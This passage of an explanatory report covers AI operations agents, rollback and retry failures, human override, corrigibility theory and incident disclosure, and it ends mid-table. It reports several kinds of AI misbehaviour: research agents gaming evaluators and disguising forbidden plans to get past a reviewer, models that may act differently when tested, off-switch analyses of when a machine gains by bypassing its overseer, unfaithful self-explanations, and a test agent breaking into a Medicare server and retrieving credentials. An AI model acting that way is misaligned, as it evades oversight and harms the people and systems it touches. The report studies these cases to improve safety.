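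Rolling back the agent itself creates another risk. If its owners restore it to a state saved before a payment, it has no record of the payment and may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites research on five agent frameworks in which restoring a saved state led to double payment. None of the recovery systems the paper reviews removes the need to compare the agent's records with those of outside services.

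### Repeating an unfinished action

The same mistake is easy to make after an outage. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* describes a hypothetical hospital purchasing agent that orders supplies just before its connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives. When the connection returns, the agent's record still reads "awaiting confirmation". Ordering again could bring a second delivery, while stopping all orders could delay supplies the hospital needs.

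People face this problem too. After a Microsoft 365 outage on 12 and 13 November 2026, the city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online payment services closed over the weekend and reopened them one by one after checks. No AI agent was involved in the outage.

Li's experiments show that checking whether an action took effect before repeating it doesn't always prevent duplicates. When a request gets no reply, it may never have arrived, the service may have carried it out but the reply was lost, or it may still be on its way. The six strongest models almost always looked up the result before trying again. When only the reply was lost, they repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56% of runs, because the lookup found nothing and the original request arrived later. When the network delivered one request twice, 74% of runs ended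 with a duplicate, and no error message warned the agent.

More careful checking can't solve the delayed case. Until a delayed request arrives, every lookup gives the same result as if the request had been lost. An agent that retries a lost request after ten minutes will therefore also retry one that will arrive after two hours, and the action will happen twice. Waiting helps only if somebody knows the longest possible delay. When every late request took 90 seconds to take effect, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even allowing an hour for the request to arrive gave the right result in only 84%.

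A check that sometimes misses the result can be worse than no check. When the service offered no way to look up the result, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87% of runs, and 13% of runs ended with a duplicate. When the models could look it up, they usually trusted what they saw, and around 30% of runs ended with a duplicate.

The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique number that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out only one request with each key and answers any repeat with the original result. When Li made every simulated service accept keys, duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%. In the delayed cases, none of the 432 repeats that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent sent the first request without a key or changed the key when it tried again.

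Trofimov and Novikov had less success with keys. In a pilot with 17 cases and one small model, the agent tended to give the same action a new number when it rewrote its program, so the keys did not noticeably reduce harm. They also considered recognising repeats by their content. That would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 bad recoveries, but it would also have flagged changes that the task required in 30 cases. A customer may, for example, mean to buy the same book twice. It is safer for the program around the agent to assign one key to each intended action and keep it through every retry. Even then, somebody should check that the original approval is still valid, as the Eurasia Review article points out, because a key doesn't stop an order that the hospital no longer wants.

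### The AWS outage of October 2025

Automation without AI can also undo its own work. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two copies of one program did this in the company's Northern Virginia region on the night of 19 October 2025. Many other Amazon services depend on DynamoDB, a database that programs find through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book.

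One program, the Planner, regularly wrote a new plan for DynamoDB's addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies worked independently so that the others could carry on if one failed. Before applying a plan, each Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in use.

That night one Enactor ran unusually slowly. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them. The slow Enactor had passed its check, but the result was out of date by the time it reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Meanwhile the second Enactor had begun deleting old plans, including the one that had just come back into use. That deletion removed all the addresses behind DynamoDB's regional name at 11:48 pm Pacific time. It also left the system in an inconsistent state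 that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

A lock like the one Stratus uses would have made the second Enactor wait, but one slow copy could then have held up all address changes. A narrower fix would be to recheck a plan's age at the moment of writing and to refuse to delete any plan in use.

The engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 am, and customers could connect again by 2:40. A check of DynamoDB alone would have passed at that point, but the disruption lasted for almost twelve more hours. The system that manages Amazon's rental servers had lost contact with many machines during the failure and tried to reconnect to them all. It had so many to reach that attempts expired before they finished, and each one that expired added another to the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system,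 which recovered by 5:28 am.

Another automatic repair then made things worse. Health checks began testing new servers before their network settings had arrived, so they marked working machines as failed. The load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, removed those machines and put them back when the next check passed. The extra load slowed the health checks, which triggered automatic failover and took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 the engineers switched off the automatic failover, and the healthy capacity returned. The last effects on the main services ended at 2:20 pm.

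Amazon disabled the DynamoDB address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. This is the company's own account, but it is detailed and doesn't make the automation look good.

### When the repair is to a model's behaviour

A developer can also treat an AI model's bad behaviour as a fault and ask another model to correct it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried this on ten alignment failures, which are ways a model can act against its developers' or users' wishes. The failures included deception, inventing facts, revealing private information and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong.

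For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about 30 minutes and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The evaluator used three to five public tests and calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved on each:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

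A model that went from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The evaluator combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on one test scored zero overall. This kept the agents from earning a high score by doing well on an easy test and neglecting the rest.

The study's tests match the four parts of a good check unevenly.

| What a check must establish | How the study tested it | What remains open |
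|---|---|---|
| The symptom has gone | Three to five public tests for each failure | Behaviour that no test measures |
| The cause has gone | A test hidden from the agents, and staged conversations of up to five turns | Whether training removed the tendency or only its usual signs |
| Nothing else broke | Tests of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions | Other abilities, and losses too small for these tests to detect |
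| The result lasts | Not tested after extensive further training | Whether later training brings the failure back |

On all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods chosen for further testing also reduced bad behaviour in almost all the staged conversations generated by a tool called Petri, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are good evidence that the agents had done more than memorise a few tests.

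Passing these tests is weaker evidence about the cause. In the shop's code, a programmer can find the line that fails to close a connection. Training changes a model's internal numbers, but the tests measure only its behaviour afterwards. A model that had learned to recognise staged conversations could pass them and behave differently with real users. In the larger-model experiments that used Petri as the training target, the researchers rejected methods that made the model more aware of being tested. This reduces the risk but depends on detecting that awareness.

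One repair can also worsen another failure, so in a further experiment Claude Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures together in an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the repaired model scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had used Petri to improve the model, so Petri was not an independent test in this experiment.

The agents sometimes tried to cheat, and the researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for it. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. Others copied the format of a test into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. However, Opus 4.8 also approved the code and reviewed the suspected cheating, so it may have missed tricks that another copy of itself would think of. The researchers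 acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison shows that agents can easily search through many methods, but not that they can judge whether a model is safe.

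*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research may look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers confident in a model that is still unsafe. The ten failures were a favourable case because good tests for them already existed. If nobody had thought to measure a failure, the agents would have no score to improve and nothing would alert the developers. Developers who keep the old model can restore it exactly if they later find a problem, but they can't take back what the retrained model has already told users.

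## Stopping the machine or taking over from it

A person may have to step in when a repair goes wrong in a way the agent's own checks miss. Engineers call the power to do this an override. The person might block an action in advance, stop it midway, reverse it afterwards or take over the whole task, and may be able to do some of these but not others. The table shows what each requires of the shop's engineer if the agent announces a rollback five minutes ahead and then takes four minutes to carry it out.

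| Override | She must notice | She must know | She must be able to | Time she has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block it in advance | The announcement | Whether the release is really at fault | Cancel the rollback | Five minutes |
| Stop it midway | That the rollback is going wrong | What a half-finished rollback leaves behind | Halt it without stranding the service | Less than four minutes |
| Reverse it | That the finished rollback did harm | What it changed, and what has happened since | Restore the newer release | Until later changes make that impossible |
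| Take over | That the agent can't fix the fault | The state of the service and everything the agent has changed | Diagnose and repair the fault by hand | As long as the shop can bear the fault |

An operator needs only a good reason to doubt the rollback in order to block it, but to take over she has to do all of the agent's work on a fault the agent has already failed to fix.

An override also has to last. The pilots' trim switches on the 737 MAX only interrupted MCAS, which soon started again. An agent that checks the payment page every minute could propose a cancelled rollback again at its next check, unless the cancellation stands until an engineer lifts it.

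### Veto windows that are too short

At the third step of authority, the engineer's protection is the time between the announcement and the action. If she needs three minutes to look at the graphs and decide, then with a five-minute window she can veto a bad rollback only if she opens the message within two minutes.

Suppose she does that for 90% of messages by day and 30% at night. If she also rejects 13.6% of the wrong proposals she checks, as Anthropic's testers did, she will veto about 12% of wrong rollbacks by day and 4% at night. The other 96% of wrong rollbacks at night go ahead, so the machine is in practice acting first and reporting afterwards.

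A thirty-minute window would give her time, but every correct rollback would start half an hour late unless she approved it early. The act-or-ask rule covers this trade-off if the catch rate counts only the mistakes she rejects before the window closes, and the harm from delay is counted over the whole wait. For some faults, any window long enough for her to respond is too long for the customers. The owners then have to choose between requiring approval and letting the machine act without waiting. They can identify these faults by sending harmless test announcements at random hours and timing the replies.

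### When stopping halfway is worse than finishing

Before each take-off, airline pilots calculate a speed called V1. Above V1, they must not begin to abort the take-off, even if an engine fails, because too little runway remains to stop. Taking off with a fault is then safer than braking.

Some repairs have a similar point. Suppose the shop's agent is moving 200,000 orders from a failing database to a new one, deleting each order from the old database once it has copied it. If the engineer stops the agent halfway, the payment page will find only half of the orders in either database. Finishing the move, or never starting it, would have kept them all in one database.

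In *Human Control* (2023), a theoretical paper on machines that people can shut down, Carey and Everitt hold that a shutdown should ideally end the machine's influence on the world and responsibly return control to the user. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists their requirements: the machine shuts down on request, keeps the person informed enough to make the request when it would help, and ensures that the shutdown does no harm. A plain off-switch meets only the first. The EU's AI Act also calls for high-risk systems to stop in a safe state.

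Designers can make stopping safer by dividing a repair into stages that each leave the service usable. The agent could copy all the orders, check the copy, and only then switch the payment page to the new database. The engineer could stop the agent at any time during the copying without losing anything. The screen with the stop button should also show what stopping now would leave behind, because she can't work that out in a few seconds.

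The right response to a stop request can therefore depend on the circumstances. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) specifies in its definition when a machine should shut down and when it should leave a shutdown request alone. It also drops an earlier requirement that a machine should never cause such a request, because a machine whose actions would lead to catastrophe might be right to encourage one. For example, an agent that discovers it is deleting genuine orders should pause and call the engineer.

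### Why supervisors lose the ability to take over

Taking over requires skills that a supervisor seldom uses. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained that the physical skills of people who once ran an industrial process by hand fade when they only monitor the machine that now runs it. An experienced operator moves the process to a new level smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and overcorrects. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore behave like a beginner when the automation fails.

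Operators also lose track of what the process is doing. Those who controlled it by hand used to arrive early for a shift to get a feel for it, while someone who takes over in an emergency has to act on very little information. Watching more closely does not reliably solve this, because even highly motivated people can stay attentive to a display that rarely changes for only about half an hour.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's first irony, that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution becomes. Automation handles the routine faults, so the operator is left with the hard ones and has less practice than before. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that switching from monitoring to controlling takes time.

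In an experiment published in 1995 by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, until the system failed. People who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions after the failure. The amount of control people kept while the system worked strongly affected how well they understood the situation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the poorer understanding was the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving answers.

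In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. More automation went with better performance while the machine worked (0.51, from 16 experiments) and with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34, from nine).

The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose the action. Among experiments with such automation, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of them measured this, so the figure is a weak basis for a design rule.

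If the finding holds, engineers begin to lose practice earlier than the four steps of authority suggest. Even an agent that only advises causes this loss if it recommends a rollback, because the engineer no longer has to work out the remedy. Giving her only the diagnosis would keep her in practice but slow repairs.

Most of the 18 experiments used students and simulated tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubt that such experiments can predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that researchers should instead derive design principles from observing complex work. This is a good reason not to apply the −0.34 to a particular control room. Lost practice is still a problem, and the shop can test for it by timing its engineers as they repair a staged fault without the agent.

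### Conflicting commands over Überlingen

A person who steps in can also make things worse if the machine is acting at the same time. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL Boeing cargo jet were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that warns pilots and then gives them a spoken command to climb or descend. The two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

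The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled part of his warning system. He noticed the conflict late and instructed the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, who did not know what TCAS had commanded and repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, killing all 71 people on board.

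The controller's instruction would probably have separated the aircraft if the Boeing had stayed level, and the TCAS commands would have done so if both crews had followed them. The danger arose because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS. German investigators found that the international rules and the manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Tupolev's crew had no clear guidance on which command took priority. A similar conflict had already occurred in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of TCAS.

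In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such a command, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

This gives the machine priority over a human, but only for the last seconds before a possible collision, and the controller remains in charge of everything else. In those seconds the machine has two advantages. It updates its measurements about once a second, faster than a controller's radar, and it has coordinated its command with the other aircraft.

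The rule still depends on the pilots, because TCAS assumes that they will begin to respond within about five seconds. Airbus later connected TCAS to the autopilot, and regulators first approved this function in 2009 for the A380. If the autopilot is on, it flies the manoeuvre itself unless the pilots disconnect it, whereas TCAS alone only advises them. This removes the delay and the need to choose between TCAS and the controller, but a pilot who disconnects the autopilot to follow a controller could recreate the conflict.

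The shop's engineer can usually make the final decision, since the shop's faults give her more than 36 seconds to act. But her command has to reach every agent working on the service. If she stops one agent's rollback while another is adjusting the database to suit the older release, the database will no longer match the software.

### The off-switch game

The machines discussed so far stop when told to, but a machine that works towards a goal may have a reason not to, because it can't reach the goal once somebody has switched it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would do better not to disable its off-switch.

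The game has two players, a human and a robot that aims to maximise value for her. The robot is considering one action but is uncertain whether she would want it. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off has a value of zero.

Suppose the robot estimates that the action has a 70% chance of benefiting her by 10 and a 30% chance of harming her by 20. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1. If it waits and she always chooses correctly, she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10, or 7. Letting her stop it raises the expected value by 6, the expected harm she prevents, because her decision gives the robot information it lacks.

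People make mistakes, and Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a simple way to include them. Let p be the robot's probability that the action is good, G the gain if it is and L the loss if it isn't. Let a be the chance that she allows a good action and m the chance that she wrongly allows a bad one. The expected value of waiting is

p·a·G − (1 − p)·m·L.

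If she errs equally often in both directions, the robot's confidence determines how high her error rate can be before acting alone has the higher expected value. The figures below keep the gain of 10 and loss of 20.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 46% |
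| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0% |

A robot that is unsure whether its action is right should wait for a human's decision, even if she is a poor judge. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting for a human who is always right, and loses by waiting for one who ever makes a mistake. These gains and losses depend on the robot's own probabilities, so a robot that is certain but wrong has the same incentive to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct, and that an underconfident one will be ineffective because it can't tell which actions are worth proposing.

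They don't think every human should have a switch. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child one, since it is clear what the car should do and the child is a bad judge of its driving. Wängberg and colleagues point out that an adult may also be a bad judge when data comes too fast for her to process, as in trading measured in milliseconds.

The game also assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that the machine can then serve even a perfectly rational human best by bypassing her. In one example, a user asks an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion program works on. All four combinations are equally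 likely.

| | Program for version 1.0 | Program for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (it crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she has to decide without knowing which program it has. On version 1.0 the program is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she accepts. The average over all cases is 1. The assistant does better if it runs the older program without waiting and asks only about the newer one, because the older program does little harm at worst. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

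If the assistant can tell her which program it has, she can decide every case correctly, and the average rises to 2. A full explanation therefore removes the assistant's reason to bypass her. But Garber and colleagues also prove that limited communication can make the machine defer less, so adding one more line to an approval request won't necessarily help.

A more basic objection is that the game assumes the robot's goal is already the human's good. *Corrigibility Transformation* calls building such a machine a difficult open problem. An owner who tells an operations agent to "restore the service" has not built one, so she can't assume that the agent's uncertainty will make it wait. She should be able to stop it from outside, for example by revoking its account's access.

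### How experienced users step in

Anthropic's records of Claude Code show that new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. After roughly 750 sessions, they do so in more than 40%. The share of turns in which users interrupt the agent also rises over those sessions, from about 5% to 9%.

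Anthropic interprets this as a change in method, from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in when needed. The two figures fit that interpretation, because someone who reviews every command before it runs can reject a bad one then and has less need to interrupt.

However, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's own account of the data, notes that the default settings at the time required manual approval. Some of the change may therefore come from users adjusting the product as they got to know it. People who found the agent untrustworthy may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Nobody knows how many of the interruptions stopped a mistake, or how many mistakes went unstopped.

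Stopping an agent midway also becomes harder as it works for longer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that, among the longest-running sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that the time between interruptions was nine times as long under auto mode as under the previous default.

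Vorwerck's article is a product post about satisfied customers, but it shows when they let agents work unattended and when they check each action. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. One agent worked from 10 pm to 5 am and left him three proposed code changes. He couldn't have stopped it while he slept, but he could still reject the proposals in the morning. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, returns to verifying each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure, where he couldn't reject a change after the agent had made it.

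### Whether a single intervention helps

An interruption helps only if it comes at the right moment and puts the work back on course. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured this with AI models as supervisors instead of people. Small AI agents did back-office work for a simulated online retailer, such as paying compensation for late deliveries. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it with another. It could intervene only once per run and didn't know whether the run would end well.

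The simulation can return exactly to any earlier state, so Canale and Soulis ran the agent from the same state five times with the supervisor's replacement action and five times with the agent's original action. The difference in success rates is the effect of the intervention. They then subtracted five points for each interruption.

Five supervisors monitored 87 runs, 62 of them heading for failure and 25 for success. All five produced net gains, from 18.1 points for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 29.1 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the runs heading for failure, interventions raised the success rate by 31 to 46 points. The supervisors also interrupted between one and eight of the 25 good runs, but this did almost no harm because the agent usually finished the task anyway.

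The test's mix of runs makes the supervisors look more useful than they would be in real work, most of which doesn't fail. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs were heading for failure and the same rates held. Gemini 3.8 Flash would rescue about 23 runs with some 124 interruptions. GPT-6 Luna, which raised the most false alarms, would rescue about 16 with some 354. At a penalty of five points each, those 354 interruptions would cancel out nearly 18 successful runs, slightly more than Luna had saved. Canale and Soulis chose the five-point penalty themselves, and 25 good runs are too few to estimate the false-alarm rates precisely. The simulation also waited for each supervisor's answer, so the test covers blocking in advance without a deadline. A supervisor in a live service would have less time.

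In a separate test, models were given the full record of a failed run, told it had failed, and asked for one correction. A bad correction could do harm. In one case, changing a refund amount cut the agent's success from three continuations in five to none. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at this task, with a gain of 45.2 points, but it gained only 30.6 points as a live supervisor on the same 62 runs. It tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. In 40% of the runs, it intervened before the step it identified as decisive when it had the full record.

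The three other models that took both tests showed no clear gap, so this one may be peculiar to a single model. But the shop's owners shouldn't choose a supervisor, human or machine, only by the quality of its incident reports, because it writes those after the result is known and has to decide on an override before then.

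## Records, reports and responsibility

If an agent deletes genuine orders, the shop's owners need to know whether it misread the fault, used a permission it should never have had, or did something an engineer had approved. They can find out only if a person or program recorded the relevant facts at the time. A useful record of the rollback of the faulty payment release would have seven entries.

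| What to record | Entry for the rollback |
|---|---|
| What the agent observed | 8% of payments failing at 14:25; open database connections climbing only on servers with the new version |
| Its diagnosis | The new release does not close its connections |
| The remedies it considered | Restart the servers (the fault would return within twenty minutes); raise the connection limit (buys about an hour); roll back |
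| The authority it relied on | A rule that allows rollback without approval above 5% failed payments, with its date and the name of the manager who set it |
| What it did | The exact commands, the servers affected, start at 14:26 and finish at 14:30 |
| The result | No failures in 600 payments by 15:30; connections steady through the evening |
| Any human response | The engineer read the report at 14:30 and let the rollback stand |

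The remedies an agent rejected and the authority it acted under matter most in a dispute, but they are easy to leave out of the log because the repair works without them. If the log shows that an agent deleted suspect records without considering moving them to a spare disk, the owners know what to change. Amazon blamed an engineer's unexpectedly broad permissions for the Kiro incident. A log entry naming the permission and whoever granted it would let an outsider check that explanation.

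The agent should record its diagnosis before it acts. A repair can succeed after a wrong diagnosis, as some did in the SREGym tests, and whoever explains the repair after payments recover will tend to credit the agent's last action. The record should also include the model's version and settings, because a developer may replace the model overnight.

Companies rarely publish full details when their agents cause harm. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on 59 public incidents, collected by the security company Manifold, in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, and 24% fully explained the root cause. Manifold sells AI security and could count only incidents that became public. The figures cover only what companies disclosed, which may be less than they knew.

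### Why the machine's own account is weak evidence

An operations agent built on a language model can explain its actions fluently, but it writes explanations as it writes everything else, by producing likely text. Nothing in that process ensures that an explanation describes what led to the command.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models often chose (A) wrongly and gave plausible reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern. In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged doing so only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may explain themselves better, but an investigator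 can't easily tell when they do.

An agent's account of what it did can also be wrong. In Li's tests, when agents had carried out an action twice, their accounts were usually wrong. An account is still useful because an engineer can test it. If it gives a network rule as the cause, the engineer can check whether the rule exists.

The person overseeing an agent needs a record that the agent did not write. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga advises companies to keep logs out of an agent's reach and to rely on those made by the systems it acts on. His company has an interest in selling security, but the advice is sound because even an agent that isn't malicious can destroy its own record. An agent asked to fix a full disk, for example, might delete the largest files, which could well be the logs.

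The shop can prevent this by letting the agent's account add entries but not change or delete them. It can also chain the entries, so that each contains a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters entry 40, its code no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. Somebody must keep a copy of the latest code elsewhere, because a program that can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every code in it. Chaining can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. The database should therefore log the deletions itself, and the approval system should log the engineer's click.

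### What to report at each step of authority

When a machine only advises, its owners should record the advice that engineers reject as well as the advice they follow. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations. The engineers follow 80, of which 76 prove right, so the agent appears 95% accurate. If 15 of the 20 they rejected were wrong, its accuracy across all 100 is 81%. Owners who looked only at the accepted advice might give the agent more authority without seeing that the engineers had caught most of its mistakes. Nobody will know whether some of the rejected advice would have worked, and the record should mark those cases as unknown, not as mistakes.

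When a machine needs approval before it acts, the record should contain the request exactly as the approver saw it. Hossain and colleagues found that people approve fewer harmful requests when the screen shows them more information. A log that contains only "approved, 03:12" doesn't show whether the engineer ignored a warning or never received one.

If a machine will act unless someone stops it, its report has to arrive early enough for someone to do so. The owners should record when the system sent the report, when the engineer opened it and when the action began. If she opened it after the action had begun, the owners shouldn't count her silence as approval.

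When the machine acts and reports afterwards, the engineer is only one of the people who need to know. If the agent has erased orders, the customers who placed them can order again or ask for their money back, but only once somebody tells them. They need different facts than the engineer does: what happened to their order, what the shop is doing about it and what they should do themselves. If the repair counts as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, they may also have a right to contest it.

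### The Medicare portal

Notification after the event failed badly in Australia in 2026. In June, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model without the full safeguards of its public products. One of its tasks was to find the government's spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by Services Australia, the agency also responsible for Robodebt. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into the server and retrieved non-public data. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) relays a statement in which OpenAI says that it had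 not authorised this and that the agent did not access individual patients' records.

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, which it had begun doing because its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. On 1 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Australia's deputy prime minister, and they did not discuss the breach, according to a Guardian Australia report relayed in Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*.

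At 2:42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

The weakness had therefore stayed open for 88 days, and OpenAI had a written record of it for the last 34. Anyone else who found it during that time could have used it. OpenAI accounts for 29 of those 34 days and Services Australia for the other five. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the minister responsible admitted the agency could handle the inbox better.

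OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Yet the notice it eventually sent was wrong on an important point. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or access keys), and a briefing for the minister on 18 September repeated this. Ten days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and the version of that statement that Gibson relays lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Almost a month of checking had not produced a reliable account, so an early notice marked as provisional would have been little less accurate.

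OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Nine days later Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, made a weaker promise to Singapore. He says in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* that OpenAI contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is confident that it has identified an incident, but he commits to no deadline. Without one, a company that waits until it is confident could take another month to notify those affected.

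Lehane's reason for caution deserves some weight. The review covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI selecting material for people to examine, and some governments want a thorough analysis before anyone contacts them. If OpenAI passed on every suspicion, agencies would soon treat its messages as false alarms. But it could send a short message once a person had examined a case and found a probable break-in. The message would include the name of the affected system, an engineer to call, and a note of what remained unconfirmed. The sender should also confirm that someone at the agency has read it.

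The email came 84 days after the breach, counting from 18 June in American time. This was slow but not exceptional. In Manifold's collection, the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days.

### Deadlines in European and Californian law

Fischer and Presta observe in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies now decide what, when and how to report after such incidents. Lawmakers have begun to limit that choice, mostly for incidents that cause serious harm.

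The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules, but they apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that decides who is creditworthy and AI used as a safety component in electricity supply or road traffic. An online shop's operations agent would probably fall outside. Four articles matter most here:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it works. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the identity of the people who verified a match.
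- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
- Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. It must give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If a serious incident occurs, it must immediately inform the provider, which is the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name, and then the authorities.
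- Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred.

The six-month minimum for logs may be too short for agents. By October 2026, OpenAI was reviewing tests that went back to November 2025, which it could not have done if it had deleted records after six months.

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as lifts and medical devices. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little to apply to before then.

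California's law on frontier AI, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of the most powerful models, whatever their customers use them for.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 |
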